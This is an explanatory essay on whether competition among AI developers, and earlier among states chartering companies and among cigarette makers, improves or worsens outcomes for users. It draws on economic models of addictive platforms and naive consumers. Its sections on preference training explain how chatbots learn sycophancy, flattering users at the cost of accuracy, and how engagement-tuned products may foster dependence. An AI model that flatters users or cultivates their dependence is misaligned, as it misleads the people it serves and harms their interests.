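# Race to the top and race to the bottom among competing AI developers

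## What the two races are and how AI firms earn money

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for users, business customers and investors. Their best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer requests in ordinary language. This competition has brought price cuts and more capable models. Critics argue that it also rewards features that hold people's attention or make them dependent.

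In a *race to the top*, a firm gains by serving users better or more safely, and rivals copy the improvement. In a *race to the bottom*, a firm gains by lowering a standard that protects users or other people, and rivals then lower theirs. Both require that the first firm gains and that others copy it, so a firm that treats its customers badly and loses them has not started a race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies "race to the top" to safety practices that rivals come under pressure to match. The two terms are older than the AI industry and come from an argument about company law.

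### The dispute over company charters

An American business can incorporate (take legal form as a company) in any state, even one where it has no offices or factories. That state's law governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders, and the state collects a fee. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, treats this as a market in which states sell law and companies buy it.

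Justice Louis Brandeis described an early version of the race to the bottom in his partial dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a Supreme Court case about a Florida licence fee that rose with the number of shops a chain owned. He recounted how the states had abandoned their old limits on corporate size in a race "not of diligence but of laxity." New York capped a company's capital at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. From 1888 New Jersey began to let companies hold shares in other companies, and businesses took their charters there. New York loosened its own law in 1890, and two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. Even so, all seven of the largest trusts existing in 1904 had New Jersey charters.

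William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the charge against Delaware in 1974. *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000) sets out his reasoning. Of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, 606 had incorporated in Delaware, and corporation services brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Because managers, not shareholders, choose where a company incorporates, Delaware had a reason to write law that favored managers at shareholders' expense, and to match any other state that offered managers more. Cary called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted the federal government to set minimum protections.

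Ralph Winter, then also a law professor, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. He argued that if a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for shares in companies chartered there. Those companies then pay more for capital than their competitors, so their profits shrink and their share prices fall further. A low share price attracts hostile bidders, who can buy the company, dismiss the managers and move the charter to a state with better law. Managers who foresee this will choose states whose laws investors like, and states that want the companies' fees will have to offer such laws. Ahdieh (2012) sums up the reply as a "race to the top".

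Both men assumed, as Romano points out, that companies can move their charters cheaply and that states compete for the fees. They disagreed about whose preferences determine the move. Romano finds that the competition has, on the whole, produced law in line with what investors want. Loewenstein agrees that Cary was wrong to predict a steady shift in Delaware law towards managers. But he doubts that states compete for charters, because he finds little sign that any state other than Delaware writes its company law to win them. Romano answers that the other states compete defensively, by revising their codes when local companies start leaving.

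Winter's mechanism protects people who can see a harm, put a price on it and sell. Shareholders can do all three, and Romano argues that company law has few important effects on anyone outside the company. Brandeis, however, worried about independent shopkeepers, workers and citizens living under concentrated economic power, none of whom set share prices. The same competition may therefore be a race to the top for one group and to the bottom for another. With AI products too, we need to ask which group has the power to punish a bad choice.

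### Engagement, dependence and user welfare

*Engagement* is how much and how often people use a product. Firms measure it by daily active users, messages sent or return visits. *User welfare* is how well the product serves a person's interests over time, which may differ from what the person approves of while using it. *Dependence* is reliance that a user finds hard to reduce or would not choose on reflection. It can be emotional, or it can come from lost skill or the difficulty of switching to another product. Heavy use alone is not dependence. A translator who uses a chatbot every working day, and would choose to on reflection, relies on it much as translators rely on dictionaries.

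Engagement and user welfare often go together. For example, a programmer whose code keeps crashing might paste the error message into a chatbot, try the suggested fix, report that it failed, and try another, until after forty messages the program runs. She has used the product a lot, and she can tell it helped her because the program now works.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot every night whether his partner is about to leave him. The answer soothes him and he clicks the thumbs-up button, but by the next evening the worry is back. Three months later, he talks to his partner less than he used to and cannot sleep without the exchange. The firm's usage records show some ninety return visits and many approving clicks, which make him look like a better customer than the programmer, who came once and left when the job was done. The records would look the same for someone whom a nightly conversation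 was helping through a difficult period. To tell these two cases apart, the firm would have to find out how each person was doing later, which counts of visits and messages do not measure.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two totals are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some such channels, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

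Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese digest of American press reports, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million pay. Consumers and businesses each bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue. Business revenue doubled in one quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%.

**Subscriptions** bring in a fixed monthly fee. Extra messages add to the firm's computing costs but not its revenue, so the most profitable subscriber is one who renews and uses the product lightly. People renew because a product is useful, but also out of habit, or because they would lose years of stored conversations if they left. That last reason is an example of *lock-in*, where what users would lose by leaving lets a firm keep them without serving them better.

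**Payment per use** applies mainly to software developers, who connect their own programs to a model through an interface called an API and pay by volume. Here the seller does earn more from more use, but buyers pay for every request and so have good reason to compare prices. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 4 September 2026 and a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 30 September. According to 孙, OpenAI's own tests showed Sol matching Astra on a set of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. OpenAI would have had less reason to undercut its own flagship within a month if its customers could not easily switch to a competitor.

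With **business contracts**, the company choosing the product can test it before signing and measure results afterwards. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise in sales to newer models and demand for business products. Such contracts reward reliability and output that an employer can check. But the employer is not always the user, and a tool can raise a department's output while its staff lose skills they would rather have kept.

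**Advertising** earns money from people's attention, and earns the most when they are about to buy something. *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues that competition becomes "toxic" under this model, especially when firms use personal data to target adverts. Because the revenue comes from advertisers rather than users, a firm that doesn't profile its users falls behind one that does. The article cites an estimate from Britain's competition authority that publishers who forgo such targeting earn around 70% less. It also reports that Meta's AI tools increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. These figures come from websites and social media, and AI firms disagree about whether advertising in a chatbot must have the same effect.

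OpenAI still earns little from advertising. By the end of August 2026, its advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, roughly 2% of the whole company's rate of about $50 billion a month later. That is less than a dollar a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT without paying, while a paying consumer brings in about $200. On these figures, OpenAI gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing that user more adverts, although this could change as its advertising business grows.

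**Investors** are the remaining source of money, and OpenAI still depends on them. Its operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, larger than its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market debut. Valuations of that size rest on expected future earnings, so a firm has reason to add users long before they pay.

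They also give it reason to want users who come back. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability supports long-term investment. Friar also holds that a way of making money belongs in the product only if it adds value for the user. Both statements can be sincere, but the programmer's habit and the anxious man's habit are equally predictable, and a revenue forecast does not record the difference between them.

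### How firms train chatbots on preferences and choose which version to release

A chatbot begins as a *language model*, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. At first it can continue a passage but is poor at answering questions helpfully. Developers commonly improve it by training it on human preferences.

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
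2. A person picks the better one. This may be a paid rater following written guidelines or an ordinary user. Clicks and choices that come from everyday use are *user signals*.
3. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the *reward model*, which reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, a prediction of how much people would like that answer.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, because a chatbot under heavy pressure to score well can settle on odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

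In step 3, developers usually turn scores into probabilities with a simple formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

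The formula has no term for truth or the user's interests. Accurate answers get higher scores if raters check facts before they choose. But if raters tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and the chatbot learns to agree. The result is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' interests. Developers can add other signals, such as automatic checks on whether code runs, and they decide how much weight to give each signal.

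Firms also make product decisions with *A/B tests*, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare how the groups behave. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the product. Suppose 60.0% of people given the old version return within a week, and 60.5% of those given a new one. With a thousand people in each group, random variation is about two percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With a million in each, random variation is about 0.07 points, so the new version is clearly better at bringing people back. A service with a billion users can therefore detect the effects of changes too slight for any one person to notice, and keep the changes that work.

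Which version wins a test depends on the measure the firm chose beforehand. A two-week test that counts return visits will favour a version that brings people back, whether by solving their problems or by leaving them wanting reassurance. Firms can also track complaints, cancellations or later surveys, but a two-week test will still miss harm that takes a year to appear.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, stresses that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluations or plans for revision, and cannot verify for themselves that a system works in their interests. Yet they tend to rely on the system more as they tell it more. Lange argues that a developer who tunes an assistant for engagement or retention can face a conflict of loyalty like that of a financial adviser with a stake in the advice, and may wrong users even if no harm follows. This is a claim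 about what firms owe people, which is a separate question from whether competition pushes firms to honour that obligation.

In Winter's argument, investors could recognize bad corporate law, value the shares lower, and sell. A company buying a coding tool is in much the same position. Someone who returns to a chatbot each night for comfort is in a different position, because he may pay nothing, cannot see what the firm trained the chatbot to do, and does not want to leave. Most AI products fall somewhere between the two, and only particular cases can show when a firm must serve customers well to win them.

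## An economic model of when competition harms users

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents a mathematical model of competition among free services such as social media, video and online games. In the model, people decide whether to join a service and how much time to spend on it. Ichihashi and Kim found that an extra competitor can make these services worse for users, and they worked out when this happens.

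### Joining a service and staying on it

The model has three steps.

1. Each firm chooses the *addictiveness* of its service, d. A higher d makes the service worse to join but harder to put down once joined.
2. The user sees these choices and decides which services to join. She may join several. If she joins none, she gets zero.
3. She divides her attention among the services she has joined. She has at most A units to spend, and each unit costs her something, such as time she could have spent working or sleeping.

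The services are free, and each firm earns more the more attention it receives, as it would from advertising.

Ichihashi and Kim use habit to explain how a feature can make a service worse and also make people use it more. Suppose early use sets a baseline, so that the user later needs more of the service to feel the same satisfaction, and a more addictive service raises the baseline further. An hour on it then leaves her less satisfied than before, but an extra minute is worth more to her, much as a glass of water is worth more to someone thirstier. She takes a long-term view when deciding whether to join, but a short-term view when deciding how long to stay. She knows this about herself, so she can protect herself by not joining. The same mathematics applies to a service that asks for personal data at sign-up. She gives up some privacy by handing over the data, but personalization then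 gives her more reason to spend time there.

Competition gives each firm a reason to limit addictiveness and a reason to increase it. A user who already has another service loses little by refusing this one, so the firm must keep addictiveness low enough for her to join. But once she has joined both, she gives more time to the more addictive one. Gaining attention by taking it from a rival, without enlarging the total, is called *business stealing*. Ichihashi and Kim prove that competing firms raise addictiveness until the user is indifferent between joining each service and doing without it. With two or more firms, that level is always above zero.

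### A worked example

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with a service that gives the user a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)) when she spends a units of attention on it, at a cost of 0.5 per unit. Each additional unit adds less benefit than the one before. On a single service with no addictiveness (d = 0), she would stop at about 0.69 units, where the benefit of a little more attention equals its cost.

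Suppose she has only 0.5 units of attention to spend. A monopolist gets all of them even with d = 0, so it gains nothing from addictiveness. Her surplus (her benefit minus the cost of her attention) is 1 − e^(−0.5) − 0.25, or about 0.143.

Suppose there are two services with different owners. If both set d = 0, each receives 0.25 units and the user's surplus is 0.192. But if one firm raises d to 0.05 while its rival stays at zero, it receives 0.275 units and the rival receives 0.225. The rival has the same incentive, so both raise d to −ln(2e^(−0.25) − e^(−0.5)), or about 0.050, above which she would drop one of them. Each firm again receives 0.25 units, but her surplus has fallen to 0.112, which is less than she had under the monopolist with half as many services.

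The comparison changes when the user has 1.2 units to spend. A service with no addictiveness would hold only 0.69 of them, so a monopolist gains by raising addictiveness, d, until joining is barely worthwhile for the user, at d = 0.307. Rivals cannot raise d that far, because the user could leave one and keep the other.

| Arrangement | d when A = 0.5 | Surplus when A = 0.5 | d when A = 1.2 | Surplus when A = 1.2 |
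|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service, one firm | 0 | 0.143 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two services, rival firms | 0.050 | 0.112 | 0.207 | 0.050 |
| Two services, run jointly | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.302 |

A rival's entry hurts this user when A is below about 0.81 and helps her when A is above that. In both cases, she is better off if one owner runs both services than if they compete, because two services with no addictiveness already take up all her attention and a joint owner gains nothing by shifting it from one to the other.

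### How general the result is

Proposition 3 extends the comparison between one firm and two beyond this example. If the user would spend all her attention on a monopolist's service even at zero addictiveness, two rivals make their services more addictive than the monopolist would and leave her worse off. If she has so much attention that a monopolist would take her entire surplus, the rivals' services are no more addictive than the monopolist's, and she is at least as well off with competition. Between these extremes, competition can leave her better or worse off.

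Proposition 4 compares competing services with the same services under joint management, which separates the effect of competition from the benefit of having more services. Joint management is better for the user when attention is scarce, meaning that addictive features mostly move time from one service to another and add little to the total. It is also better when there are enough services and the first moments on each are valuable enough. When attention is plentiful, competition is at least as good for the user.

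The scarce-attention result depends on how the monopolist breaks a tie, as Ichihashi and Kim acknowledge. With 0.5 units of attention, the monopolist earns the same at any d from zero up to about 0.21, where the user's surplus reaches zero. They assume that it chooses zero. If it chose 0.21, competition would help the user. In Proposition 5, they address this problem by making addictiveness costly to build. A monopolist then has no reason to pay for a feature that brings in no extra attention, while rivals still pay to take attention from each other. If the cost is high enough, the user is better off under joint management however much attention she has.

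The firms also lose in that case. Each would earn more if a common limit held addictiveness to the level a joint owner would choose, so they may have a commercial reason to accept a shared rule. Limiting the user's time is less effective. In the example with 1.2 units, a limit of 0.69 on her total use brings a monopolist's addictiveness down to zero, but rivals reduce theirs only to about 0.09 because they still compete for shares of her remaining use. Her surplus under rivalry rises from 0.050 to 0.107, but no limit on total use can entirely remove rivals' incentive to make their products addictive.

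### Three conditions that reverse the harm

**The user can join only one service.** Firms then compete for all of her attention, and she joins one with zero addictiveness. In the example with 1.2 units, her surplus is 0.153, three times what she gets when she can use both services.

Chatbots meet this condition only in part. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. In the month before the survey, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% Gemini. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% chose different assistants for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders at businesses, most of which ran several AI models at once.

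Even a person who uses one assistant for everything lacks some of the protection she would have in the model. There, firms fix their designs before she joins, but real AI companies keep changing their chatbots after people have settled in, when lock-in may already have weakened users' threat to leave.

**Firms earn from prices instead of attention.** If a firm charges a fixed fee, extra attention earns it nothing, and addictiveness lowers what it can charge. All firms therefore set d = 0, and more competition always helps the user. But she may still be worse off than with free services. With 0.5 units of attention, each of two rivals would charge about 0.049 and leave her a surplus of 0.095, less than the 0.112 she gets from the two free, slightly addictive services. The option of dropping one service and spending the time on the other protects her. That option is worth more when an extra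 minute on the other service is more rewarding, so firms that earn from attention have to offer her more to keep her.

A chatbot subscription is close to this kind of price. In Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT's users and 18% of Gemini's had a paid plan, including plans from an employer or school. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but they might subscribe later and investors see them as a sign of growth, so their attention has some value to OpenAI even when it shows them no adverts.

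**Competition helps users when the feature that raises use also raises quality.** Such a feature persuades more people to join and wins more of their time, so firms competing for either will produce more of it, and users gain however much attention they have. A coding assistant that makes fewer mistakes meets this condition, but flattery that brings people back while giving them worse advice does not. Memory of past conversations can help users by saving them from repeating themselves, but it can also make it harder for them to leave.

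The first two conditions concern the market, but this one has to be checked separately for each feature, because the same company can be in a race to the top on accuracy and a race to the bottom on flattery.

### Users who misjudge the harm

The user in *Addictive Platforms* knows what each design will do to her. Someone who takes flattery for good advice does not.

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models an established social media platform and a newcomer. Each chooses what share of its feed, h, to fill with content that holds attention but lowers well-being. Some users, called rational, consider this harm when choosing a platform, while the others, called naive, ignore it. At any given level of harm, the established platform is at least slightly better than the newcomer.

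Suppose the established platform is worth 1.2 − 2h to a user and the newcomer is worth 1 − 2h. While everyone is on the established platform, it has to give users a benefit of at least 1, because otherwise the newcomer could attract the rational users with a harmless feed (h = 0). It therefore sets h = 0.1, and naive users get the same feed as everyone else.

Now suppose the rational users have moved to the newcomer. The established platform has only naive users left, who stay whatever it shows them, so it fills the feed with harmful content and each of them gets −0.8. The rational users no longer have a good alternative, so the newcomer can raise its harmful share to 0.5, at which point they get nothing from using it. All users are worse off than when they shared a platform. Banchio and colleagues prove that users always do better in an equilibrium where all of them are on the established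 platform than in one where some have joined the newcomer, even if the established platform's advantage is tiny.

The share of rational users determines which outcome occurs. If it is small, the established platform serves only naive users, and rules that help the newcomer compete benefit no user. If it is large and the established platform has a strong advantage, users do better under competition than under monopoly. In between, competition can be worse than monopoly. In the example above, a monopolist could keep rational users with a harmful share as high as 0.6, while a platform facing a newcomer might have to lower it to 0.1, and keeping those users may no longer be worth the lost engagement.

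*Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the model, cites evidence that up to 60% of social media users have self-control problems of the relevant kind. That evidence does not establish a comparable figure for chatbot users.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) applies a similar distinction to advice from AI. Two users lean in opposite directions on a question, and an assistant flatters each of them by slanting its evidence towards that user's leaning. Users who expect the right amount of flattery discount it, so on average it does not mislead them. Users who expect too little mistake some of the flattery for evidence, so the advice does less to bring their choices together. Flattery therefore harms the users who underestimate it, and they are also the least likely to leave because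 of it.

People can learn to see such traps, but it takes effort. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) gives the example of a flexible loan with low minimum repayments. A naive borrower chooses this loan expecting to repay early, then pays only the minimum while interest builds up. A borrower who has thought about her own habits chooses a loan with fixed repayments instead. When the trap is worse, more people find it worth the effort to think about their habits.

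This restrains a monopolist. Let x be the loss that a customer suffers by staying naive, and F(x) the share of customers who find that loss large enough to justify the effort of avoiding it. The monopolist maximizes [1 − F(x)] × [x − L(x)], which is the share of customers who stay naive times the extra profit from each of them, where L(x) is the value lost by distorting what they buy. Raising x increases the profit from each naive customer but reduces the number who stay naive.

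Competing firms cannot hold back in this way. Each has to make the offer that looks best to a naive customer, and a firm that made the trap less severe would lose her to a rival because its offer would have to look worse. Balzer and Young find that competition always helps consumers if the number of naive people is fixed. If people can learn, competition may make the trap so much more severe that the effort of avoiding it outweighs what they gain from better terms. Whenever competition lowers welfare in this model, the share of naive consumers stays the same or falls. A regulator who counted only the victims could therefore see fewer of them and credit a better-educated public, even though the market had become worse for consumers.

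They expect competition to help users more reliably with goods that people tend to underuse, such as gym memberships, than with goods they overuse, such as gambling. By that reasoning, competition among AI tutors should worry us less than competition among chatbots that people find hard to stop using.

### Rivals with different biases

Competition can also protect people from firms that want to mislead them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models a user who has to choose an action and consults AI assistants that know things she does not. Each assistant's provider wants to steer her towards the actions it prefers.

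The paper's main example is a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a treatment is worth q to the patient. One company's assistant has an objective equal to q plus 1 if the doctor prescribes that company's drug and q minus 1 if she prescribes its competitor's. The competitor's assistant has the opposite bias. The doctor should not trust either assistant alone, but the average of the two objectives is exactly q.

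The general assumption is that the user's objective lies close to the *convex hull* of the providers' objectives, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to one. A constant may be added to the average, and ε is the largest remaining gap between the result and the user's objective. In the drug example, ε is zero.

Suppose the user tests every assistant and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. If she did worse than that, any provider could win her by offering the perfectly aligned assistant. In equilibrium no provider would prefer the resulting outcome, so no weighted average of their objectives would favour it either. But one of those averages nearly matches the user's own objective, so she could not gain more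 than 2ε from the change, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who consults all the assistants, provided that a perfectly aligned one could teach her the best action.

To test whether suitable averages exist, they had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios. Its scores under one prompt represented the user, and its scores under 100 rewordings of that prompt represented imperfect assistants. The best weighted combination of assistants had about 52% less error than the best single assistant. On film ratings, where real people's average scores represented the user, the reduction was at least 71%. An unweighted average did worse than the best single assistant on the films, so the weights matter. In small simulations of the selection game, adding a second provider usually brought a significant gain. These experiments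 support the assumption about averages but do not show that AI companies compete in the way the theorem requires.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the user, who must know how each assistant behaves and draw correct conclusions from what it tells her. She represents people who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) relaxes this restriction by studying many users with different interests.

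A more important limit for commercial chatbots is that the model assumes providers care what the user does, whether or not she chooses them, and gain nothing from being used. If every provider also profits from long conversations, any weighted average of their objectives includes a bonus for time spent. Competition can cancel biases that point in different directions, as the drug companies' do, but not a bias that all the firms share.

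### The argument that social media had too little competition

In a March 2025 article, Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, blame weak competition for the way social media holds attention. People join a network because others are on it, which also makes it hard to leave. A dominant platform can therefore keep its users without giving them the best experience. Advertisers pay and users do not, so the platform designs its feed around what advertisers value, ranking posts by how likely each user is to click, comment or keep watching.

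They compare this to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest ate them on impulse and had meant to eat better. Researchers have built some feeds that favour posts approved of by people on opposing sides, and others that use surveys asking whether recent posts were a bad experience. Platforms rely on these methods much less than on predicted engagement. Cooper and Arnao argue that stronger competition would have produced feeds that users valued more.

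TikTok is an obvious difficulty for this argument. It entered a concentrated market, grew very quickly, and led YouTube and Instagram to build similar products, yet the new feeds were designed to hold attention. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok is also funded by advertising, so it found better ways to serve advertisers. That is reasonable, but it means that more rivals are not enough if they all earn money in the same way. The copying also fits Ichihashi and Kim's account of business stealing, in which firms funded by attention respond to a rival by making their own services harder to stop using.

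Neither account applies directly to chatbots. OpenAI still earns most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, and a chatbot is useful even if nobody else the user knows has joined. A company selling a less absorbing chatbot would have to overcome users' habits and the history they have stored elsewhere, but it would not have to persuade their friends to switch too.

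## Cigarettes: rivals copied nicotine design and avoided competing on health

From the mid-1930s, six companies sold nearly all the cigarettes Americans smoked: American Tobacco, R.J. Reynolds, Liggett & Myers, Philip Morris, P. Lorillard and Brown & Williamson. Smokers pay by the pack, so a company earns most from people who smoke heavily and never stop. All six therefore had a reason to make cigarettes hard to give up. But they also wanted each other's customers, many of whom worried about their health.

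### Ammonia and the success of Marlboro

Nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco, takes two forms in smoke. Most of it carries an extra proton and stays in the smoke's droplets. In less acidic smoke, more of it loses this proton and becomes *free base*. *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke* suggests that free-base nicotine reaches the smoker faster because it crosses cell membranes more easily and because it evaporates, so it does not first have to leave a droplet.

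The pH scale measures acidity, with lower numbers meaning more acid. In water, the free-base share of nicotine is about 1 / (1 + 10^(8 − pH)), or 1% at pH 6, 3% at pH 6.5 and 9% at pH 7. These figures are only a guide to what happens in smoke, but they show how an alkali such as ammonia might triple the free-base nicotine in a cigarette's smoke without adding nicotine to the tobacco.

*The secret and soul of Marlboro* (Stevenson and Proctor, 2008) reports that cigarette companies already used ammonia to bring out certain flavours, puff up the leaf and help turn tobacco into manufactured sheet. By the early 1960s, it found, Philip Morris was also using ammonia to convert nicotine in smoke to free base. According to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes*, the company discovered this effect while studying the ammonia-treated sheet in Marlboro. It could then sell a cigarette with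 less tar and nicotine that still satisfied addicted smokers. Marlboro's market share rose suddenly in the 1960s, and in 1972 it became the world's best-selling brand.

R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel and Winston, analyzed Marlboro's chemistry to find out why it was selling so well. The campaigning web page *How Tobacco Companies Free-base Nicotine* quotes a Reynolds paper marked "SECRET", which says the study was prompted by the "vigorous sales growth" of competing brands, especially Marlboro and Kool. By 1973, according to PR Watch's *What Have They Been Smoking?*, Reynolds had concluded that Philip Morris had made a "deliberate and controlled" change to the chemistry of its smoke. The rest of the industry then began using ammonia to make the same change.

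The companies later disputed this account in court. In the *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), they argued that they used ammonia to compete on taste and other sensations, and that "impact" and "satisfaction" in their researchers' writing did not refer to how the lungs absorb nicotine. They added that the government's own experts had admitted that ammonia did not affect pH and that faster absorption was an untested theory. Later evidence gives their doubts some support. *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers* describes a study that found no difference in blood nicotine between people who smoked cigarettes with different amounts of ammonia. However, the study included no cigarettes with very little ammonia, so it could have missed an effect that levels off at low doses.

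Marlboro's cowboy advertising may also explain much of its success, so the evidence that rivals copied the chemistry is stronger than the evidence that the chemistry increased sales. Rivals copied it because they thought it sold cigarettes, and a smoker choosing between two packs could not see the chemical difference.

### Fear advertising and the tar derby

Smokers complained of coughs and sore throats long before scientists tied cigarettes to cancer, and companies used these complaints to sell cigarettes. Chesterfield's slogan was "Not a cough in a carload". *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970* (Calfee, 1985) explains why a company might use such a slogan even though it reminds people that cigarettes make them cough. John Calfee was then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising.

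An advertisement that frightens smokers shrinks the whole market, but the advertiser bears only its own share of the loss. Suppose smokers buy 100 million packs a week, and an advertisement cuts every brand's sales by 3% but also wins the advertiser a million packs from its rivals. A company that was selling 6 million packs loses 180,000 and gains a million. A company that was selling 35 million loses 1.05 million and gains a million, so it sells fewer packs than before. Small companies therefore have more reason to raise the subject of health than large ones.

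Events in the early 1950s fit this reasoning closely, as Calfee recounts in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986). In 1950, two careful studies found a strong correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Lorillard, with 6% of the market, brought out the filter-tipped Kent in 1952 and promised "real health protection". Philip Morris, then also one of the smaller firms, said its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". All four smaller companies ran such advertisements, but R.J. Reynolds and American Tobacco, which together held 59% of the market, never did.

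Cigarette sales per person had risen almost without a break since 1931, but they fell by 3% in 1953 and by another 6% in 1954. News of the cancer research would have frightened smokers even without the advertisements, so Calfee cannot attribute the whole fall to competition. But he points to 1964, when the Surgeon General's report brought more publicity and companies could no longer appeal to smokers' fears in their advertisements. Sales per person fell by 3.5% that year and recovered over the next two years.

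The FTC ended the fear campaigns. In autumn 1954 it circulated draft guides that barred advertisers from mentioning the throat, lungs or other parts of the body. The guides also barred claims about tar and nicotine without "competent scientific proof". *Tar* is the sticky residue of smoke, which contains many of its cancer-causing chemicals. The guides allowed advertisements about taste and pleasure. Companies had changed their advertising by the time the commission formally issued the guides in 1955, and sales recovered.

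Smokers kept buying filter cigarettes, hoping they were safer, but no longer had figures to compare. Filter brands grew from 10% of the market in 1954 to 35% in 1957. Meanwhile, the companies loosened the filters to improve the flavour. A Kent tested in 1955 gave off six times as much tar as one tested in 1952. In 1957, *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* published new measurements showing that filter cigarettes generally gave off as much tar as plain ones.

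The published figures started the *tar derby*, in which companies competed to advertise the lowest numbers. Lorillard improved Kent's filter, and other companies brought out new brands or cut the tar in old ones. Average tar and nicotine, weighted by sales, fell by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959, after hardly changing in the previous thirty years. In autumn 1959, all six companies introduced new brands with less tar. As measured by tar, this was a race to the top. Outsiders had started it by publishing a number that smokers could compare, and even the two largest companies had to follow.

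That December, the FTC's staff began private talks with the companies. The staff would now treat any tar figure as an implied health claim and require evidence from studies of disease to support it. Lung cancer takes so long to develop that nobody could have supplied such evidence for years. Early in 1960, the commission announced a "voluntary" ban on tar and nicotine claims. Duke, one of the new brands, replaced "lowest in tars" with "designed with your taste in mind".

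The commission had reason to distrust the figures. In a historical overview of tar and nicotine testing, Peeler stresses that companies began advertising these figures before there was a standard test, so each could choose the method that suited its brand. Calfee replies that most advertisements relied on outside measurements, usually those in *Reader's Digest*. The commission changed its mind in 1966, after appeals from the American Cancer Society and others, and started its own testing programme the following year.

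Calfee argues that the ban almost stopped progress on tar. *Reader's Digest* tests in 1961 and 1963 found little change, and the magazine blamed the missing figures. Measurements of individual brands in *Illusion of filtration* complicate this claim. The particulate matter in a Salem, which includes its tar, fell by about a fifth, from 28 milligrams in 1960 to 22 in 1965, so companies could still improve a cigarette without advertising the fact. But this fall was much slower than the one during the tar derby.

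### The objection from "light" cigarettes

Calfee believed that lower tar saved lives, and cited later studies in which lung cancer deaths fell roughly in proportion to tar. But the tar figures came from machines that smoked every cigarette in the same way. People smoke for nicotine, and if a cigarette gives them less of it, they can draw harder, take more puffs or light another. Many later brands sold as "light" also had tiny holes that let air into the filter. Smokers could cover these holes with their lips and fingers, but the machines left them open.

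Suppose a company halves both the tar and the nicotine in a cigarette. A smoker who smokes enough to make up the missing nicotine takes in as much tar as before, although the advertised tar figure has halved. In the case covered below, a federal judge found that cigarette makers had known for years that smokers of "light" brands often smoked more to get the nicotine they needed (*Cigarette makers lose their appeal of landmark ruling*, Los Angeles Times).

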